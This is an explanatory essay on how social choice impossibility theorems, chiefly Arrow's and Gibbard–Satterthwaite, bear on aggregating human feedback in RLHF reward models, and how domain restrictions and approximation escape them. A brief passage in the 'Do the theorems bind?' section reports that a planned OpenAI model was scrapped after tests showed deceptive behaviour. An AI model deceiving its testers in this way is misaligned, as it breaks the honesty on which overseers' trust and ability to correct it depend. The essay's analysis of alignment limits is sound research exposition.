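# How impossibility theorems about aligned AI can be escaped by restricting domains or accepting approximation

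## Arrow's theorem, and what an impossibility theorem leaves open

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no procedure of a certain kind can meet every demand on a certain list. The best-known example is from economics, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences into a collective ranking can satisfy five conditions at once, though each seems mild on its own (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Economists then spent decades working out how much the theorem rules out, and they found several ways around it.

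More recently, researchers have proved similar impossibility theorems about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some concern training a model on the judgments of people who disagree. Others concern getting truthful answers from a system, checking it before anyone relies on it, specifying its goals, or being able to shut it down. Whether the economists' remedies work here too depends on what each theorem assumes, so it helps to begin with Arrow's theorem and a small example.

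### Eleven raters and a cycle

Suppose a company asks eleven raters to compare three responses, A, B and C, that a chatbot has produced for the same prompt. Each rater ranks all three:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Voting theory calls the responses alternatives and the full list of eleven rankings a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into a collective ranking, a winner or a lottery.

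The obvious rule is to compare the responses two at a time and follow the majority. Seven raters to four prefer A to B, nine to two prefer B to C, and six to five prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other head to head.

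Any ranking of the three must therefore overrule somebody's majority. The order A, B, C overrules only the six who prefer C to A, which is the slimmest of the three majorities, and the company might sensibly settle for that. Arrow wanted to know whether any rule could do this sort of thing acceptably on every profile, and he wrote down what "acceptably" would have to mean:

- Universal domain. The rule must produce a result for every logically possible profile. There are 13 ways to order three alternatives if ties count, so eleven raters can produce 13 to the power 11 profiles, about 1.8 trillion.
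- A complete and transitive result. The output must compare every pair of alternatives and must never run in a circle.
- Pareto. If every rater strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The collective ranking of A against B may depend only on how each rater ranks A against B. Opinions about C must make no difference to it.
- No dictator. There must be no rater whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every profile, whatever the others want.

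Arrow's theorem is that with three or more alternatives no rule satisfies all five. (With two alternatives, majority rule does.)

### Why the conditions collide

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives an argument short enough to work through with the eleven raters. It assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions, then shows that one of the raters must be a dictator.

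In any profile where every rater puts B first or last, the collective ranking must also put B first or last. Suppose instead that, for some other options A and C, it put A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now let every rater move C above A. Because B is at one end of every ballot, the raters can do this without changing how they rank A against B or B against C, so by independence the collective rankings of those two pairs stay the same. Transitivity then puts A at least as high as C. But every rater now prefers C to A, so Pareto requires C to be strictly above A, which is a contradiction. This argument relies on universal domain, because the rule has to cover the rearranged profile.

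Next, suppose all eleven raters rank B last. By Pareto, B is also last in the collective ranking. The raters then move B from last to first on their ballots, one rater at a time. After the final move, Pareto puts B first collectively, so some rater's move must be the first to lift B off the bottom. By the previous step, that move takes B straight to the top. We call this rater the pivot.

The pivot controls the group's ranking of A against C. Suppose the pivot ranks A, B, C, everyone who moved earlier has B first, and everyone who had yet to move has B last. These other ten may rank A against C however they please. On A against B, the ballots match those from just before the pivot's move, when B was at the bottom of the group ranking, so the group ranks A above B. On B against C, they match those from just after the move, when B was at the top, so the group ranks B above C. By transitivity,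 it ranks A above C. By independence, that result depends only on how the voters rank A against C, so the group ranks A above C whenever the pivot does, even if all ten others prefer C.

Only pairs that include B remain. The same argument with C in B's place shows that some rater dictates between A and B. That rater must be the pivot, because the pivot's move alone changed the collective ranking of A and B.

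Majority rule is a good test of the proof's method. With eleven raters, the pivot is the sixth to move. Suppose the first five rank B, C, A, the sixth ranks A, B, C, and the last five rank C, A, B. Majorities of six put A above B and B above C, as in the proof, but a majority of ten puts C above A. Majority rule thus avoids making the sixth rater a dictator, but only by producing a cycle.

### Choosing a winner, and lying about it

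Often a group only needs to pick one alternative rather than rank them all. Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, introduces the second classic theorem by suggesting that such a group can perhaps get by with less than Arrow demanded. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently showed that a similar problem returns when people can misreport their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a single winner for every profile without using chance, and allows at least three alternatives to win, is either dictatorial or not strategyproof.

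The Borda count illustrates it. Under this rule, an alternative scores one point each time a rater places it above another. In the example, A gets 12 points, B gets 13 and C gets 8, so B wins. If one of the five raters who rank A, B, C reports A, C, B instead, that lowers B to 12, level with A. If ties break alphabetically, A wins, which is what the rater wanted. One of the two raters whose true order is C, A, B can also make A win by reporting A, C, B, giving up on C to stop B.

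The same switch also violates independence. One rater moved C, and this changed the collective comparison of A and B even though no rater changed their mind about those two. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem are closely related. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) formalizes two of Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem in higher-order logic and derives Gibbard–Satterthwaite as a corollary.

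Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to the complaint about lying that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Changing the ballot format doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for "game forms", which are games without utilities attached to their outcomes, and in which participants might submit rankings, star ratings or anything else. Only a trivial game form can guarantee every participant a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Still, "open to manipulation" means only that some voter on some profile could gain by voting insincerely. To do so, the rater above needs a one-point gap, a favourable tie-break and a good guess about ten other ballots.

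### From ballots to reward models

Developers of language models run something rather like this election. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number meant to reflect how much people prefer it. They then train the language model's policy, its rule for choosing what to write, towards responses with high rewards. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write the chance that a person prefers response a to response b as

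P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where r is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards mean a 50 percent chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73 percent.

No set of rewards can reproduce the eleven raters' majorities, because that would require r(A) above r(B), r(B) above r(C) and r(C) above r(A). The best fit to all 33 comparisons puts B about 0.12 above A, and A about 0.5 above C, so it gives B a 53 percent chance of beating A, although 64 percent of the raters prefer A. The fitted order, B, A, C, is necessarily the Borda order.

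A reward model never cycles, because it produces numbers, and numbers always form a complete and transitive ranking. In the example it violates independence instead, because the fitted rewards of A and B become equal if one rater swaps B and C.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The raters are the voters, and the alternatives are stretches of interaction with the model. Any way of combining the raters' preferences that meets Pareto, independence and transitivity must give all authority to one rater. Mishra also used Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can both respect unanimous preferences and protect a private sphere of choice for two or more people. Mishra concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, and recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build models narrowly aligned with particular groups of users.

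The theorems are sound, but Mishra's conclusion goes further than they do. They show that no rule satisfies every condition on every profile, and Mishra concludes that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some dimension. That conclusion would need evidence about users' actual preferences. When all eleven raters agree, for example, majority rule gives everyone what they want. Mishra also observes in a footnote, however, that the no-dictator condition is very weak, since a rule that split all the power between two raters would satisfy it. A rule can therefore pass Arrow's test without being what most people would call democratic.

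Dai and Fleisig asked a prior question, which is whether RLHF is an election at all. They found four main differences:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an endless space of prompts and responses |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank everything | Raters, not always representative, who each compare a few pairs |
| Output | A winner, or the top few | A reward for any response, including ones nobody has rated |
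| Yardstick | Axioms, or the welfare that the outcome delivers | How well the rewards generalize to new prompts and responses |

Several of these differences do not help against Arrow's theorem. The theorem needs only three alternatives, so having an endless supply doesn't avoid it, and sparse comparisons give the rule less information than Arrow allowed. Dai and Fleisig give the space structure by modeling each rater's reward as a weighted sum of features of the text, but the eleven-rater cycle can still occur. With two or more features, raters with different weights can put three responses in all six possible strict orders, unless the responses lie on a line.

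They also consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a score. That is plausible, since each rater contributes only a small part of the data. But it is a judgment about how much one person can shift the result, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not measure.

### Where the theorem can give way

Results like Arrow's show that no rule of a given type exactly satisfies all the listed conditions on every input in a given domain. Every such rule therefore violates at least one condition somewhere in that domain. The violation may affect a tiny fraction of the 1.8 trillion profiles or most of them. These results don't establish how often violations occur, how much harm they do, or which condition to give up.

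One way to escape the theorem is to restrict the inputs. If the two raters who rank C, A, B are removed, the other nine have majorities for A over B, B over C and A over C, so there is no cycle. Arrow accepted that universal domain is sometimes the wrong demand. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a rule need not handle someone who wants a smaller one. But excluding a few odd profiles isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a typical proof needs every ordering of just three alternatives, so a useful domain restriction has to remove the profiles that cause cycles, and the people who rely on it need some reason to think those profiles won't occur. Mishra's narrow alignment is a proposal of this type. It requires a family of models instead of one, and it works only if the people within each group agree enough, which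 Mishra does not test.

Changing the kind of output a rule returns may also avoid an impossibility. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers only rules without chance, so it doesn't apply to a rule that returns a lottery. But some relaxations of the output help very little. Gibbard also showed that requiring the collective ranking to be transitive in its strict preferences, but not in its ties, adds only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed group determines the collective preference when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference that goes against their own.

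Arrow's conditions are also exact, in that each either holds or fails, whereas engineers usually work to a tolerance. Dai and Fleisig add a tolerance to unanimity, so that the reward model must respect a preference everyone shares only when each person's margin exceeds some small amount ε. One can relax honesty the same way, by requiring that nobody gain more than ε by misreporting.

Finally, one can change the conditions or the information that the rule uses. The encyclopedia quotes a remark that Arrow's theorem concerns trying to do too much with too little information. In Arrow's theorem, the rule uses only rankings. Suppose instead that raters grade each response, say from "terrible" to "excellent", and the rule orders responses by their median grade. With an odd number of raters, this rule satisfies versions of all five conditions restated for grades. The raters must mean roughly the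 same thing by "good", because otherwise a similar impossibility applies. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover this way of voting.

Each of these moves changes the problem without contradicting the theorem. Its value for AI depends on whether the new problem is still the one developers face, and on what they gave up by changing it.

### Do the theorems bind?

People disagreed about what Arrow's theorem implies long before chatbots existed. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent. Others reply that a sensible procedure never had to meet all five conditions, which Arrow himself called value judgments. Dai and Fleisig agree with the latter. They call it "naive" to infer that democracy with direct public input is untenable, because which properties are desirable depends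 on the decision at hand. On this reading, an impossibility theorem shows developers which properties conflict, and they can use it to decide what to give up.

Pessimism about AI need not rest on theorems. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed deceptive and otherwise misaligned behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded by calling perfect alignment an unattainable goal. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he argued from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Giving a machine a fixed objective worked well enough in the laboratory, where a robot could do little more than roll to the lift and someone could foresee most of the consequences, but it stops working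 in the open world. Russell's argument describes a domain restriction that held only in the laboratory, and this is a better reason for worry than the mere existence of an impossibility proof.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the fullest recent case that the limits matter in practice. The paper gathers worst-case results on checking and monitoring AI systems, along with evidence of failures in training, and concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann concedes that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But the paper argues that approximate alignment isn't good enough at scale, because rare failures add up when millions of people use a system and can spread when systems copy themselves or interact. A failure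 rate of one in a million over a billion uses a day would mean a thousand failures daily. However, this argument depends on the failure rate, which has to be measured for a particular system and use because a theorem of Arrow's form does not provide it.

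## Restricting the preferences a voting rule must handle

The cycle among the eleven raters disappears once the two who rank C, A, B leave, because the remaining nine have what economists call single-peaked preferences, which Duncan Black described in 1948. When the three responses are placed on a line in the order A, B, C, each of the nine has a favourite and, on each side of it, prefers nearer responses to farther ones. Equivalently, none of them ranks a response below two others that lie on either side of it. The two raters who left violate this condition because they rank B below both A and C.

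A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that every voter likes options less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. This is most plausible when the options are quantities. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose ideal income tax rate is 20 percent. It would be odd for this politician to rank 70 percent second and 40 percent third.

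### The median voter

Suppose five housemates must agree on a thermostat setting, and their favourites are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees. The housemates who want 20, 21 and 23 all vote for 20 over any lower setting, because the lower setting is further from their favourite. Those who want 17, 18 and 20 vote for 20 over any higher setting for the same reason. So 20, the middle favourite, beats every other setting by at least three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, and the result is called the median voter theorem.

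Cycles further down the ranking are impossible too. In a cycle of three options, the one in the middle of the line loses to a second option, which loses to the third. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so someone would have to rank the middle option last of the three, which nobody with single-peaked preferences does. With an odd number of voters, majority rule therefore gives a complete and transitive ranking and meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain. Geanakoplos's proof fails here because it needs raters to reorder A and C freely while B stays at the top or bottom of every ballot, and some of those ballots are not single-peaked.

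The median also removes the incentive to lie. The housemate who wants 18 cannot lower the median from 20, because reporting any number up to 20 leaves it unchanged. Reporting 22 would change the five numbers to 17, 20, 21, 22 and 23 and raise the median to 21, which is further from 18. Similarly, if the housemates who want more than 20 lied, they could only lower the median, and the one who wants 20 already has it. Averaging the reports would reward lying. The average is 19.8, and the housemate who wants 23 could raise it to 20.8 by asking for 28.

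Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules share this property. Fix the line in advance, and consider rules that treat all n voters alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one. Moulin's theorem is that such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it adds n − 1 fixed values to the n reported favourites and takes the median of the whole list. Economists call the fixed values phantom voters. Five housemates get four phantoms, so the rule picks the fifth of nine numbers:

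- With two phantoms at each end of the scale, the phantoms cancel out and the rule picks the ordinary median, 20.
- With all four at the bottom, it picks the lowest favourite, 17.
- With all four at 19, it picks 19 unless all five housemates want something higher or all five want something lower. This would suit a house with a default that people should leave only by common consent.

Voters still cannot gain by lying, because the phantoms never move and a false report can only push the result away from the person who makes it. Groups cannot gain by lying together either. But the line must be fixed beforehand. Elkind and her co-authors point out that if the rule derived the line from the ballots, a voter could change it by lying.

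Other restrictions on preferences help much less. If people want a polluting factory as far from home as possible, each ranks sites by distance from a least favourite site rather than a favourite one, and Elkind and colleagues report that a strategyproof rule can then choose between at most two sites. If the options lie on a circle, like times of day, majority cycles and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility both return.

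### How much the restriction excludes

Single-peakedness is a demanding condition. If the options are arranged on a fixed line, a voter must rank one of the two end options last. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last must be one of the two new ends, and so on until one option is left. With m options, the voter makes m − 1 choices between two ends, which gives 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings. With three options, 4 of the 6 possible rankings are single-peaked, but with ten, only 512 of 3,628,800 are, or about one in 7,000.

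In 1966, Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition called value restriction. Any three options must include at least one that no voter ranks first among the three, or that no voter ranks second, or that no voter ranks third. Single-peaked profiles satisfy this condition because no voter ranks the middle option of any three last. Value restriction rules out majority cycles. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The first two majorities share at least one voter, who must rank the options A, B, C. By the same reasoning, some voter ranks them B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B. Each option is then ranked first by one of these three voters, second by another and third by the other, so the profile is not value-restricted.

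Value restriction doesn't permit many more rankings than single-peakedness does. With six options, a value-restricted list can contain at most 45 of the 720 possible rankings, compared with 32 for a single-peaked list. Conditions of this kind can't be much looser. If every voter may choose any ranking from the same list, the list must be value-restricted to rule out cycles for some odd number of voters. A particular profile can still avoid a cycle without meeting the condition. For example, if the eleven raters had split 7, 2 and 2 instead of 5, 4 and 2, A would have beaten both B and C, and B would have beaten C.

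### Two dimensions

The median voter theorem depends on the options lying along a single line. Suppose three housemates must settle both the temperature and the heating budget. Each combination is a point on a plane, and each housemate prefers points closer to their own ideal, with the three ideals forming a triangle. If a proposal is off the line through two of the ideals, moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both, so two of the three housemates vote for the change. No point lies on all three lines through pairs of ideals, so every proposal loses to some other.

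Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters, an unbeaten point generally has to be one voter's ideal, with the other voters' ideals paired off in exactly opposite directions around it. A small change in one person's preferences can destroy that balance. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that, without an unbeaten point, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other, so whoever sets the agenda can steer the group to any outcome. The housemates could choose the median temperature and the median budget separately. With these distance-based preferences, none of them would have a reason to lie, but a majority would prefer some other combination.

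Extending single-peakedness to more dimensions doesn't restore the guarantee against cycles. Under the definition that Elkind and her co-authors use, every profile over four options is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile over sixteen options is single-peaked in three, so the condition cannot rule out a cycle in either case.

### How often random voters cycle

The guarantee needs a strong assumption, so it matters how often cycles occur without it. The usual benchmark assigns each voter one of the six strict rankings of three options, independently and with equal probability. With three voters, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6 percent) produce a cycle.

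For larger groups there is a formula from Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*. Record the results of A against B, B against C and C against A as +1 or −1. A cycle means that all three are equal. If the same rule decides each contest, then

P(no cycle) = 3/4 − (3/4)s

where s is the average product of two of the results. A single voter's answers to "A over B?" and "B over C?" match in two of the six rankings and differ in four, so for one voter the average product is −1/3. A dictatorship copies one voter, which gives s = −1/3 and no cycles at all. For majority rule with very many voters, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the limit s = 1 − (2/π) arccos(−1/3), about −0.216. The chance of no cycle is then 91.2 percent, and the chance of a cycle is 8.8 percent. It rises further with more options.

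Arrow's theorem alone leaves open whether a cleverer rule could get that figure close to zero, since with eleven voters and strict rankings the failure could be confined to one profile in 363 million. Kalai proved that, for these random voters, only rules that are very nearly dictatorial can have a very small rate of cycles. Mossel (2009) gives the precise statement in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*. If a rule for three options satisfies independence, ranks each option above each other one exactly half the time, and produces a cycle with probability below ε, then it agrees with some dictator except with probability below Kε, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters. A "dictator" here may also be a voter whose ranking the rule always reverses.

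Mossel extended this to any number of options and dropped the half-the-time requirement, which adds rules that nearly always put certain options on top. The resulting bound is far weaker: the guaranteed chance of a cycle is exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C, so at ε = 0.1 the exponent is −C × 10²¹. The result shows that the chance cannot shrink to zero as the electorate grows, but it has no practical value as an estimate.

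The importance of these results depends on how the random voters are drawn. Under the benchmark, the population splits evenly on every pair of options, so chance decides every majority. Mossel also covers other distributions, but only those in which each ranking is as likely as its reverse, and these split every pair evenly as well. Now suppose a tenth of a large population ranks A, B, C and the rest rank at random. Then 55 percent prefer A to B, 55 percent B to C and 55 percent A to C. A large enough sample will almost certainly show the same three majorities, so majority rule almost never cycles, and it is far from a dictatorship. But if a third of the population holds each of the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, large samples almost always produce a cycle. A milder change in the distribution also affects the probability of a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*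 (2012) treats every tally of the six rankings as equally likely, instead of every voter's ranking, and finds a limit of 1 in 16.

### What real rankings look like

Studies of actual elections have mostly found few cycles. The broadest count here, in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), found a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of its elections. Another 8 percent had an option that tied at least one pairwise contest but lost none. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every option lost to some other, so the majorities must have cycled. These rates vary widely, and among rankings of cities only 37 percent had a Condorcet winner and about 35 percent had no unbeaten option. Many of these "elections" are sports results, such as Formula 1 races, and are weak evidence of how citizens vote. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), however, holds that there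 is still too little research to know how common cycles are, and notes that some large elections have had them.

Single-peakedness cannot fully explain their rarity, because real profiles are almost never exactly single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, the standard public library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of strict rankings. Researchers therefore measure how close a profile comes, for instance by counting the voters or options they would have to remove, or the swaps of neighbouring options they would have to make on the ballots.

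*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) measures closeness to single-peakedness by the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. It uses data from nine deliberative polls in Texas, New Haven, Australia and Britain, covering thirteen issues. In each poll, the organisers interviewed a random sample of the public, brought participants together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and then interviewed them again. Between the two interviews, the share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by about 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy, but did not rise on the three most prominent issues, which included the future of the British monarchy. The increase was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5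 points among those who knew less.

More people came to see the options as lying along the same line, even though agreement about the best option fell slightly on average. In New Haven, the organisers varied the order of the two topics. On sharing tax revenue between towns, each group's gain came largely or entirely in the period when it discussed that topic, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the change.

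The same data also show that a group's preferences may need little structure for there to be an option that no other beats. List and colleagues report such an option for each of the thirteen issues, both before and after deliberation. One question about the goals of a Texas electricity company had an unbeaten option before deliberation even though only 24 percent of participants had preferences that fitted the best line.

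Nearly single-peaked preferences make a cycle less likely but don't rule one out. Nine of the eleven raters fit the line A, B, C, and the group still cycles. Those nine prefer A to C by only five to four, so the other two can reverse that majority. A cycle is impossible if the people who don't fit the line are fewer than the smallest majority margin among those who do, because then they cannot reverse any result.

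An economist who relies on a restriction thus has to show that the actual population satisfies it, or that the exceptions are too few to matter given the margins. Naming the line before looking at the rankings helps, because with three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of any group will fit some line, and one chosen afterwards can fit well by chance. The evidence also has to come from the people whose preferences the rule will combine, whether voters or raters of chatbot responses, and has to concern the question they will face. In New Haven, 52 percent of participants fitted a single line on revenue sharing before the weekend, and 80 percent did afterwards.

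## Do people's judgments of AI responses have enough structure?

A reward model gives every response a number, so it can reproduce the raters' majority preferences only if those preferences never form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, the absence of cycles is also enough, because the majorities then put the responses in a single order and the model can assign numbers that follow it. They also argue that cycles almost always occur when there are many responses.

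### Many responses, few raters

In their model, each rater has a strict ranking of n responses to a prompt. The simplest version makes all rankings equally likely, like the benchmark in the previous section. The more general version, called the Luce model, gives each response a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, and picks each next response with a probability proportional to its weight among those left. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, the first response comes top with probability 4/7. If the number of raters is fixed at three or more and the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, then

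P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n.

The case of three raters and equally likely rankings shows why. If we split the responses into separate groups of three, each group has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance of no cycle anywhere is at most (17/18)^(n/3) for n responses. With 300 responses, that is 0.3 percent. A similar argument works for the Luce model, because drawing a ranking from it is equivalent to drawing an independent random score for each response.

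Raters rarely face such long lists, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To train InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time (OpenAI, quoted in Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*). For nine responses, the argument above guarantees only a 16 percent chance of a cycle, although the true chance is higher because of overlapping groups.

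The assumption about the raters matters even more. Under the Luce model, a rater prefers response i to response j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), where wᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. A reward model can therefore represent the population perfectly, and when the weights differ, the cycles in the theorem come from sampling too few raters. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 2.5 percent of the time, and 101 raters less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the number of raters stays fixed, adding responses brings cycles back, because more responses are nearly tied. Cycles persist with any number of raters only when the weights are exactly equal, as in the benchmark.

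The theorem shows that a small panel's majorities become inconsistent over a large set of responses, but whether a whole population's preferences cycle is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues report that about 6 percent of possible populations cycle over three responses, but they got this figure, which matches the 1 in 16 from the previous section, by drawing the shares of the six rankings at random. For a cycle in real data, they cite a 2001 study of a large electorate. Rates from other fields vary so widely that they are a poor substitute for measurements on chatbot responses. Measuring the rate directly would take several raters on every pair, for at least three responses to the same prompt, so datasets with one label per pair are not enough.

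### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from those same single labels. They start by asking why RLHF works well in practice when fitting a reward model amounts to a Borda count, which can pass over a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with five raters and three responses, X, Y and Z. Two raters rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three to two, but X gets 7 Borda points to Z's 6, so the fitted reward puts X first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this tendency to favor broadly acceptable options with chatbots that feel like "the safe average", and suggests that the statistics of the loss may contribute to their blandness.

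Xiao and colleagues prove that the problem goes away if exactly one person compares each pair. The fitted reward then puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and if the majorities form a complete ranking, it reproduces that ranking. The reason lies in how the fit works. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, where the prediction for response i adds up the chances that i beats each other response. A higher reward means a higher prediction, so the rewards must follow the order of the wins. (A response that wins every comparison has no finite best reward, but a small penalty on large rewards solves this without changing the order.)

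When several raters compare each pair of responses, a response's "win" over another is the share of raters who prefer it, and ranking responses by the sum of these shares gives the Borda order. With one label per pair, each share is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of other responses a response beats, and ranking by that number is the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner beats all the other responses, so it has a higher score than any of them.

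But the winner in this theorem is the winner according to the recorded labels, which may not be the population's. Suppose a company picks one of the five raters at random for each pair. The label on X and Y will certainly favour X, since all five agree. Each of the labels involving Z has a 60 percent chance of favouring Z. There are three possible results:

- Z wins both its comparisons, with probability 36 percent, and comes first.
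- X beats Z as well as Y, with probability 40 percent, and comes first.
- Z beats X but loses to Y, with probability 24 percent, and the labels cycle.

So X comes first more often than the true Condorcet winner does. In the third case, all the rewards are equal, even though every rater prefers X to Y. With only one label per pair, the disagreement isn't recorded, and whose view counts depends on chance. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot cycle, but the reward then matches that person's ranking. That ranking puts Z first with probability 60 percent and X first with probability 40 percent.

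The theorem has two other conditions that practice may not meet. It requires a label on every pair, which for nine responses means 36 comparisons, but Xiao and colleagues say the usual practice is at most one label per comparison. If some pairs have no label, there may be no response that has beaten all the others. The theorem also assumes that each reward can be set independently, but a real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Suppose a thousand similar prompts each have responses like X, Y and Z, and each pair gets one label. If the model treats the prompts alike, the labels will in effect be pooled, with about 600 for Z over X and 400 for X over Z. The fit will then return to the Borda order and put X first.

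Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF largely incidental, a result of the cost of labels. They recommend that developers who can afford several raters per pair replace the individual labels with a single majority label before fitting. If every rater ranks all the responses and each response's reward can be set freely, this method puts Z first in the example and respects unanimous preferences. In a cycle like that of the eleven raters, each response beats one other, so all three tie. But the method needs enough raters to identify the majority. If 60 percent of a large population prefers Z, a random panel of five will have a majority for Z only 68 percent of the time. Majority labels also discard the margin, so a vote of six to five counts the same as eleven to nil.

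### Rewards that depend on features

The lost margins become a problem once the rewards are constrained. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a theory for this case called linear social choice. As in Dai and Fleisig's model, each rater ranks responses by a weighted sum of the responses' features. The reward must also be a weighted sum of these features, with one set of weights for everybody. This resembles a reward model in which a fixed network turns text into features and a final layer weights them.

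The model restricts the domain severely. With two features, raters can put ten responses in at most 90 different orders, whereas single-peaked preferences allow 512. Cycles like that of the eleven raters are still possible, though. The limit on the reward also creates a new difficulty, as a small example in the style of Ge and colleagues' shows. Three raters compare four responses that differ in detail and politeness, both measured relative to response C. Two raters give detail a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 20, and the third gives them weights of −1 and 0.

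| Response | Detail | Politeness | Score from each of the first two raters | Score from the third rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 22 | −2 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 21 | −1 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All three raters prefer D to C, the first two because it is slightly politer and the third because it is slightly shorter. But the best Bradley–Terry fit to their 18 comparisons has a weight of 0.23 on detail and 0.35 on politeness, which puts D below C. D would rank above C only if the weight on politeness were more than ten times the weight on detail. Such weights would fit the other comparisons badly, since A and B differ only in detail and two of the three raters prefer A. C and D are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

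The fit thus violates Pareto, which even the Borda count satisfies when rewards are unconstrained. Ge and colleagues prove that every standard convex loss violates Pareto on some profile. Such losses also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the ranking formed by the majorities whenever there is one and some set of weights can produce it. In the table, that ranking is A, B, D, C.

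Majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto. When no set of weights can produce the majority ranking, the rule has to overrule some majority, and the directions alone don't indicate which majorities are unanimous. The positive result that Xiao and colleagues obtained for majority labels therefore depends on their assumption of free rewards.

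Ge and colleagues' solution is a modified Copeland rule. It first picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can put first without violating a unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continues down the list. Each step requires solving some small optimization problems, and the finished ranking satisfies both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. Using the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous as well as which response each majority prefers, although developers could estimate both from samples.

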